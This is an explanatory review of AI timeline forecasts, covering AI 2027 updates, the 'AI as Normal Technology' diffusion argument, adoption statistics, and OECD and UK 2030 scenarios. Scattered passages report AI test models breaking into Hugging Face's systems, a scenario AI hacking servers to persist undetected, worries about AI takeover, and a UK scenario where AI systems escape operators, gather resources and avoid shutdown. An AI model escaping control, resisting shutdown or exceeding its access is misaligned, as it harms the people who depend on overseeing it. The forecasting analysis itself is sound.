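The December model has a new first milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. The table shows how the two main forecasters' medians have changed.

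| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo, Lifland and a third forecaster all moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland "snapped back" early in 2026.

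**April 2026.** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the earlier dates, including METR's faster trend and strong results from new models. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The revision may be sensible, but he based it on his favorable impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement. With his doubling time of four months, it moves the Automated Coder's expected arrival about six months earlier.

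**August 2026.** *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods that don't depend on task horizons. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates "uplift", or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1, which means no help, counts as zero.

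Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because growth speeds up as full automation gets closer. If current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, the simple calculation would give a date a year later. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

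Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from task horizons, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, and admit that they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, had a median of January 2029.

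**November 2026.** METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates from the report that AI's own contribution has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

All the forecasters now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

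They reached these dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement, or "taste", gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending workers' own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028.
- The team's main model gives February 2027, if they keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7.

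The February date deserves the least weight. The model gave those futures a very low probability, so there is little reason to trust its predictions of what happens next in them. The other methods are not independent of one another, because much of the evidence comes from METR's report and Anthropic's figures. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic is going through a one-off change, several of these dates are too early.

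Reactions varied. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

All the latest dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The authors had not agreed on this assumption until August, so their earlier forecasts are not strictly comparable. A successful pause would make the dates wrong, but it would not show that the model was wrong.

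### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contains enough numbers for a self-assessment, which compares how far each quantity has moved in reality with how far it moved in the scenario. If a test score takes 20 months to rise as much as it does in 13 months of the scenario, its pace is 65% of the scenario's.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave an overall result of 58–66% in February 2026. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. The mean of all 15 would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They revised the headline figure to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

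Kokotajlo uses the percentage to adjust his forecasts. In the scenario, an Automated Coder is due around the start of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until March 2028. The method assumes that reality keeps following the same path at a constant fraction of the speed, which is a strong assumption because AI accelerates its own development in the scenario.

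One percentage also covers very different results:

| Prediction | How reality compared |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading AI company | Ahead of the scenario |
| Its stock-market or private valuation | 44% of the pace in February, later about on trend |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | Far behind in August, five months ahead in November |
| Public concern about AI | No increase in the survey the authors chose |
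| China centralises its AI research by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

An author discussed the first two rows in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. The average for revenue and valuation had been 80%, although one was ahead of the scenario and the other was far behind.

The third row changed for two reasons. First, AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. The estimate for the end of that year was about the same as the original estimate for its beginning, so the grade barely reflected the real improvement during 2025, as a reply on the AI Futures Project site explains. Second, METR's report sharply raised the estimate. The estimate had kept the grade low but then became the strongest evidence for a fast takeoff, though it rests on one company's private data.

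AI 2027's largest numerical error was in its forecast of public concern, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August. The group suspects the survey was a poor choice, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but it is hard to credit a prediction after changing how to measure it.

In the story, the Chinese government merges its leading AI researchers into one group and sends over 80% of new chips to a single protected site. This either happens or it doesn't, so it can't be scored as a percentage the way test scores and revenue can. The authors judged that the episode's title, "China Wakes Up", had not come true, although they thought two of its details were about right: a Chinese lag of six or seven months and a 12% share of the world's computing power.

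The security predictions have also had mixed results. In the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself from criminal hacking groups by mid-2026, but the authors doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached that standard, since neither is yet secure against its own AI agents. The danger from AI hacking came earlier than predicted. OpenBrain's staff discover in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to hack into servers and survive there undetected. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face's systems six months before that date, though breaking in is easier than staying hidden.

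The job predictions in AI 2027 have hardly been tested so far. The scenario has AI taking some jobs and creating others by late 2026, which is compatible with almost any unemployment rate. AI 2027 also predicts that companies will almost stop hiring new programmers in July 2027, which is a stricter test. But hiring will depend partly on whether the leading company releases its models, so this prediction could fail even if AI develops the predicted capabilities on schedule.

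## AI as normal technology: a diagram with slow diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that when members of the AI 2027 team ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they reply that it will look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

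AI 2027 mostly describes how fast AI improves inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on what happens after that, and think AI's economic effects would still be slow even if research on AI methods could speed up without limit.

### Four stages with different speeds

The diagram in "AI as Normal Technology" puts stages in order without dating them. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use through society, which may require companies to reorganise or legislatures to change the law. RAND's stages of capability, deployment and transformation follow much the same order.

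Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, include a fuller version of the diagram. It splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and lists an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
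| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps professionals | A product has to work reliably as well as impressively |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tool; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The third column is the most useful for reading a timeline. A benchmark measures only invention, so a reader couldn't infer the other three rows from METR's chart of task horizons, even if it were entirely accurate.

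Chess and driving show how innovation can lag behind invention. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, played chess against itself for a few hours and became better than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the new data improved the software. But this took over two decades because crashes cause harm, so the cars couldn't learn from millions of failures as a chess program can.

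Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. This caution can be sensible. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already found.

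Regulators enforce some of this caution. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. A medical system that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors.

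Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it can depend on many people agreeing to change at once. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not upgrading is obvious, and a better language model would not end the delay.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economist Paul David, who studied how American factories adopted electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to the summary in Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Their share reached about half roughly forty years after the first stations opened, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

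The delay came largely from the way factories were built. As Newport explains in *On the Dynamo and Email*, a typical factory had one huge steam engine that turned shafts under the ceiling, and belts and pulleys carried the power down to closely packed machines. Owners who bought an electric motor often put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so the motor saved them little.

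The better design gave every machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order the work required. This made production lines practical. Workers had more autonomy but needed different training. Factories could only learn to run this way by experimenting, and each industry had to do some of the experimenting itself.

According to a web summary of David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, redesigned factories spread once power was cheap, old plants were ready for replacement, and a building boom was under way. Total factor productivity, which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it, grew about five percentage points faster in 1919–1929 than in the decade before. About half of that acceleration was statistically tied to the new motors.

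Steam was also slow to bring economic gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that Britain's gains came only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise its overall growth by much.

Some causes of the forty-year delay apply less well to AI than others. An insurance company doesn't have to wait for its building to wear out before it changes how it handles claims, and it doesn't need a new power station nearby, although its AI supplier might. But it does have to work out who checks the AI's decisions, what the claims staff should do instead and who pays when the system makes a mistake. This resembles the trial and error that factory owners went through. AI's delay could be far shorter if old buildings and expensive electricity caused most of the earlier one, but "decades" is a reasonable guess if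 the main cause was learning to reorganise.

### The case that AI will spread faster

A company can deliver a finished AI product to every customer over the internet the same day, whereas power companies had to run a cable to each factory. The usual evidence that this speeds adoption is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the chart that made that number famous because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until your friends join, with Spotify, which at first required an invitation, and with Netflix, which charged a subscription. They add that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives a figure of 400 million weekly users by 2025.

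Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI gave ChatGPT users access to reasoning models, but almost a year later fewer than 1% used one on any given day. The example also supports the case for fast diffusion, because use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that chose the right model automatically. Most users had needed only an easier way to select a model, without new laws or a reorganised workplace.

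Falling prices are another reason to expect faster diffusion. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. On this view, a great many people could eventually afford today's most expensive uses of AI, even if the models never improved again.

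The most important argument is that AI might help to deploy itself. An AI agent might read a company's manuals, write the software that connects it to old databases, and show the staff how to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. Sarma and colleagues describe this as part of the case for fast diffusion. If the argument is right, we can learn little from figures on today's weaker systems about how fast AGI would spread. Hammond and Aschenbrenner rely on versions of this argument.

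Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the technology. A more capable agent still can't approve itself as a medical device or accept legal liability. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. This reply is convincing for hospitals and courts but less so for advertising or software, where there are few regulatory barriers and a new company can build its whole business around AI without reorganising an old one.

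### How many people use AI, and how much

In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. "AI as Normal Technology" cites a study which estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Both ends of that range are based on a 25% increase in output per hour worked with AI. At 3.5% of working hours, this adds 0.035 × 25% = 0.875% to total output. If people used AI for 20% of their working hours, it would add 5%, even if the number of users stayed the same. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe and a programmer who runs agents all day both count as users, so the 40% figure doesn't reflect how much each person uses AI.

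Differences in how much people use a technology also complicate comparisons with older ones. Personal computers reached 20% of Americans within three years of the first mass-market product. Generative AI reached twice that share within two years. But a computer was a large purchase that its owner probably used for hours, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers if adoption is measured in hours of use.

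More recent figures for adoption range from 11% to 88%. The 88% figure comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). The 11% figure comes from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), which studied the annual reports of the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index and also quotes the US Census Bureau's regular business survey. For public services, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and the EU.

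| Group | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the AI Index, 2025 | Adoption by the organisation | 88% |
| Public-sector workers in the EU | The worker uses AI | 65% |
| The same workers | The employer has formally adopted AI | 19% |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees, March 2026 | AI used in any business function in the past two weeks | 35.3% |
| All US businesses, April 2026 | The same | 19.8% |
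| S&P 500 companies, 2025 | AI used in production or deeply integrated | 21% |
| The same companies | AI deeply integrated into business processes | 11% |

These numbers are compatible. The Census figure gives every business equal weight, and most American businesses are small, while large ones are much more likely to use AI. The wording of the question also matters. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI "in the production of goods and services", and 10% of businesses said yes. It then began to ask about any business function, so a single line through the old and new results could mislead. Europe had the same measurement problem in 2023, when one official count found AI in 8% of EU enterprises and a private survey found it in 33%.

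A yes-or-no question gives limited information, even when everyone agrees on the wording. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a European survey of whether workers use AI on the job. The answers correlate closely (0.86) with official figures on company adoption across industries and countries. This is good evidence about where people use AI, but the survey had no questions about how often they use it or for what.

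Esnaashari and colleagues come closest to measuring the gap between adoption and adaptation. Of the workers who used AI, 79% thought it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had raised what was expected of them. If managers knew that their staff could now do far more, they would presumably ask for more. Many employees seem to be using AI to finish the same work a little sooner, in offices that have otherwise not changed.

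The 79% may also be too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by using annual reports, in which American law forbids materially misleading statements. They had an AI model read the passages about AI and score each company from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (deep integration). The share of companies scoring 4 or 5 rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. If the share follows an S-curve through those two points, it will pass 50% in about 2028, roughly six years after it was 5%. Electric motors took about two decades to make the same increase.

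That comparison somewhat overstates AI's spread. The motor figures measure motors' share of all factory power, whereas a company counts as an adopter even if AI does only a small part of its work. In addition, two-thirds of the deeply integrated companies were in the technology sector, where many sell AI. Only about 4% of S&P 500 companies outside that sector had reached that level. But companies don't have to describe every use of AI, so some may be further along than their reports suggest. The data also end in 2025, before the agents of 2026.

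### Revenue, jobs and productivity

Customers value AI enough to pay for it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is twelve times as much as a year earlier, and no electricity company of the 1880s grew that fast. But four quarters at that level would equal only about 0.2% of American economic output. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers benefit, since a bank may pay for a million AI answers that help nobody or for one program that saves it a lot of money.

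The labour market has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) also describes stalled hiring. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. It can also stay flat while one group suffers, for example if companies keep their existing programmers but hire no graduates.

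Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. The true effect could be smaller, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or larger, because the count omits jobs that were never advertised. Goldman Sachs also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest. Those jobs partly hide any losses, and many will end when construction stops.

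Radiology illustrates the risk of predicting job losses from AI capabilities. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasts now show the profession growing for decades, apparently not because radiologists beat AI at any particular task. He suggests that a job may be more than the tasks that make it up.

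Productivity figures are the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and so far they support it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the effects in labour surveys and official records were modest compared with those in experiments. Yu and colleagues found no difference in revenue per employee between companies that had adopted AI and those that hadn't. They did find a "J-curve" in profit margins, which dip early in adoption and are higher at companies further along. They don't claim that AI caused this, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

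A flat productivity line is hard to interpret, though. Productivity could be flat because the tools are disappointing, or because companies are spending this year on retraining and new systems that won't raise it until 2029.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Anthropic's research institute, models three paths to 2030, including one with much faster change. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in the monthly figures. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even on the extreme path, the labour market could still have looked ordinary in 2026.

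Low unemployment in late 2026 is compatible with both "AI as Normal Technology" and AI 2027, which places the large job losses in 2028. It is therefore only weak evidence for one view over the other. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of large job losses by now.

The events of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's diagram less well outside the economy. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. Criminals could use AI agents without waiting for regulators or retraining a workforce, and a few companies settled famous mathematical problems without any wider diffusion. The diagram works best for effects that require millions of people to change how they work.

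### The 2026 version

Narayanan and Kapoor have since put more weight on how disruptive the change will be. In his slides, Narayanan wrote of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead describe a "turbulent period" that will require "dramatic institutional change". They announced a new research organisation, STABL, to study it.

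Narayanan and Kapoor now call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. Calling AI transformative is less of a reversal than it seems, because their 2025 essay already compared AI with electricity.

The new essay has a chart with no time axis. Its vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society, and its horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Kapoor and colleagues put many heads of AI companies at the top left because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics are there too, since they try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. People at the bottom right treat today's professions and rules as fixed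 and want AI to fit around them. STABL belongs at the top right, with people who take both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously.

Placing careful forecasters in the top left is slightly unfair. AI 2027, for example, models the limits on AI research in some detail. It covers obstacles in hospitals, schools and courts in much less detail, and the criticism is fair there.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show why the obstacles deserve study. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI made discovery instant, patients would wait eight years instead of twelve, and no further improvement in discovery could shorten the wait. Someone at the bottom right of the chart might end the analysis there, but Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether regulators could safely accept some tests run on computer models, or whether trials could be run more efficiently. If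 testing also took half as long, the wait would fall to four years.

The forecast of slow diffusion therefore depends partly on what governments do. A country that reformed its drug trials, licensing rules and liability law could feel the effects of AI much sooner than one that didn't, even if both had the same models.

Their view of self-improving AI has changed more. In 2025 they barely discussed it, because they thought better technical design couldn't overcome obstacles in the outside world. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. Measuring progress towards self-improving AI is now the first item on STABL's research agenda.

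They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, such as the year's mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended tasks. They tested the latter by having leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". The researchers plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

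## Government scenarios for 2030: the OECD and the United Kingdom

AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" each argue for one pace of change. Officials have to plan before anyone knows which is right, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK Government Office for Science have each published a set of scenarios to 2030 in which AI improves at different speeds. Neither set is official policy.

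The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses evidence up to October 2025. It describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates.

### Nine scores for each path

Each path ends in 2030 with scores on the OECD's nine AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and the 2030 scores are the same if progress stalls.

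| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
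| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to check one's own reasoning and judge how confident to be. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in ordinary physical surroundings.

The table separates abilities that a single curve would merge. Even on the fastest path, for example, robots stay a level below people. But the scores are whole numbers, so they can miss slow change. Hobbs and colleagues expect some improvement in all nine abilities on the slow path, yet five of the scores stay the same. The scale also stops at 5, so a variant with superintelligence gets ">5" for seven abilities.

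The eight variants, two for each path, allow for some abilities improving much faster than others, whereas the main paths assume that the present pattern continues. In "Forgetful AI", creativity and vision advance quickly but memory doesn't. Problem solving and social skills suffer too, because both depend on remembering what has already happened.

Which path AI takes depends partly on computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Training it might need six gigawatts of electricity, compared with about 20 used by all American data centres together. Progress from reasoning training was expected to slow much sooner. Developers had been increasing the computing power for it about tenfold a year, but from about 2026 it could grow only as fast as the total available for training, roughly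 fourfold a year. AI's path also depends on whether practice on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, improves AI at other tasks.

Each of the four paths has a historical precedent, but the precedents don't help predict which one AI will follow. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster and faster.

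### The four paths as curves

Hobbs and colleagues also draw the paths as curves on one chart. The vertical axis shows METR's task horizon for software at an 80% success rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 26 minutes at that rate. Each curve follows a simple rule, and the last column below shows the horizon that rule gives for mid-2030, starting from GPT-5's release.

| Path | Rule | Task length in mid-2030 |
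|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then no change | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | About 135 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month, from about mid-2029 |

On the slow path, if the first doubling takes seven months, n doublings take

7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1) / 0.3 months

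Task length doubles about 4.8 times in the 58 months to mid-2030 at this slowing rate, compared with 8.3 times on the steady path. The 3.5 extra doublings make tasks on the steady path more than ten times as long.

The accelerating curve assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the original AI 2027 timelines model. Hobbs and colleagues call this number "relatively arbitrary" and show how other values change the date. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach this scenario in 2027. With a 3% reduction, AI would reach it in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037.

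They end the chart at one month because they doubt that task length is a useful measure beyond that. Their month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, because it includes nights and weekends, whereas METR's month is 167 working hours. The written scenarios also count nights and weekends. If progress continues, they have AI in 2030 completing software tasks of "24 days" half the time. That figure is 137 minutes doubled eight times, or about 585 hours, which would take a person 73 eight-hour days. An official who reads "24 days" as working days will therefore underestimate the task length by a factor of three.

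AI's progress in software is also a poor guide to its progress in other kinds of work. The time a self-driving car can drive without human help was doubling only every 20 months. By 2030 it reaches ten hours on the slow path and one day whether progress continues or accelerates, so the two faster paths differ little for taxi drivers by then.

### Why the OECD gives no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues thought the future too uncertain to assign probabilities to the scenarios. They interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The AI performance the experts expected by 2030 matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. Some also thought a halt was plausible, and some thought superintelligence was plausible. Others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

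Nine interviews are too few to produce reliable odds, so the decision is reasonable. But presenting the four paths at similar length makes them look equally likely, even though the experts' answers favoured the middle two. Readers learn this only from a short discussion near the end of the paper.

The paper says very little about how each path would affect jobs, schools or courts. It mainly covers how society affects AI, since investment, regulation and public opinion can all speed up or slow down progress. The closest it comes to describing a social effect is its account of how much supervision AI needs. If progress stalls, people still have to write detailed prompts and check the results, but if it continues, they set goals and limits and leave AI to work within them. A labour ministry could use this account to estimate how many people employers would still need, but the paper doesn't provide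 that estimate.

### How the UK arrived at five scenarios

British officials wrote AI's social effects into their scenarios. They drafted the first set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office published the report, dated January 2024, in April 2025.

Workshops and desk research produced a list of 27 uncertainties, which the office grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It defined two extreme outcomes for each in 2030, such as tightly controlled or open access to AI, which made 32 possible combinations. The office then compared the outcomes in pairs and dropped the combinations that seemed incoherent. This left 13, and experts helped choose five of them by voting for the most varied and interesting. More than 70 experts contributed to the project overall.

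The elimination step relies on the experts' beliefs about which conditions are likely to occur together. For example, they thought that low global cooperation fitted best with less safe AI. If such a belief is wrong, the step may remove a future that could happen, and officials who test their plans only against the final five scenarios will miss it.

For the 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario and added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty. This raises the number of possible combinations to 64, but there are still five scenarios. They are grouped into three trajectories by what AI can do in 2030. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the third, it outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

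| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 is the lowest level the office considered plausible for 2030. AI with a capability score of 1 is still much better than the AI of June 2026, and people still use AI widely at an adoption score of 1.

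The second trajectory is supposed to continue current trends. In it, AI can by 2030 complete tasks that take an experienced person "a month or longer". This is rather cautious on METR's measure, since even if task length doubles only every seven months, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in spring 2028. But at the same pace, it would reach 80% success on such tasks in the second half of 2029, close to the office's date.

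The office gives two speeds for the growth in task length. In its introduction, it says that task length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. In its evidence annex, it puts the doubling time at seven months. The office warns that METR's figures come from structured tasks and that its own trajectories are not simple extrapolations of them, but a reader still can't tell which speed would count as a continuation of the trend.

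The British and OECD middle paths look alike, partly because some of the same people worked on both. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, also advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. One of the OECD's nine experts came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British scenarios. The similarity between the two paths is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

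### A chart with no time axis

The Government Office for Science draws each scenario as a radar chart with six axes, one for each uncertainty. Lines joining the scores form a six-sided shape. Slow Burn's shape bulges towards security, and Take-Off's towards capability and labour displacement.

This avoids one weakness of the timelines in earlier sections, because placing adoption beside capability doesn't suggest that one follows from the other. It also lets a reader compare two whole scenarios at a glance. But the size of a shape isn't meaningful, because high security is good while high displacement usually isn't. The area also depends on the order of the lines. With the same scores, Slow Burn's shape would cover 60% more area if its three highest scores were side by side than if high and low scores alternated.

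The charts also leave out the written scenarios' dates, which is a larger loss because some of those dates involve strong assumptions. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029, large and sudden job losses begin that same year, and unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030. RAND's example had fifteen years between the capability and the job losses. In the British scenario there is almost no gap, and the radar chart doesn't show this.

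Take-Off makes the same assumption and borrows Aschenbrenner's phrase "drop-in remote workers" for the AI systems that flood the workforce. The missing delay would have been obvious on an ordinary time axis.

### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

The Government Office for Science describes the AI in Slow Burn and Open Frontier in nearly the same words. The AI writes almost all code and handles well-defined errands as well as a competent assistant, but people are still better at open-ended work. Capability is 1 in both scenarios, but adoption and labour displacement are both 1 in Slow Burn and 3 in Open Frontier.

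In the Slow Burn scenario, populist parties campaign against AI. Companies worry about its reliability and their legal liability, and they use it widely but give it little freedom to act. AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early twentieth century, and most of the jobs lost are junior ones.

In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download become almost as good as the best private ones. Companies can cheaply adapt these models to their own work and give them much more freedom. AI spreads at about the pace of the internet in the early 2000s. Banks, technology companies and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Criminals benefit from the same open models, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

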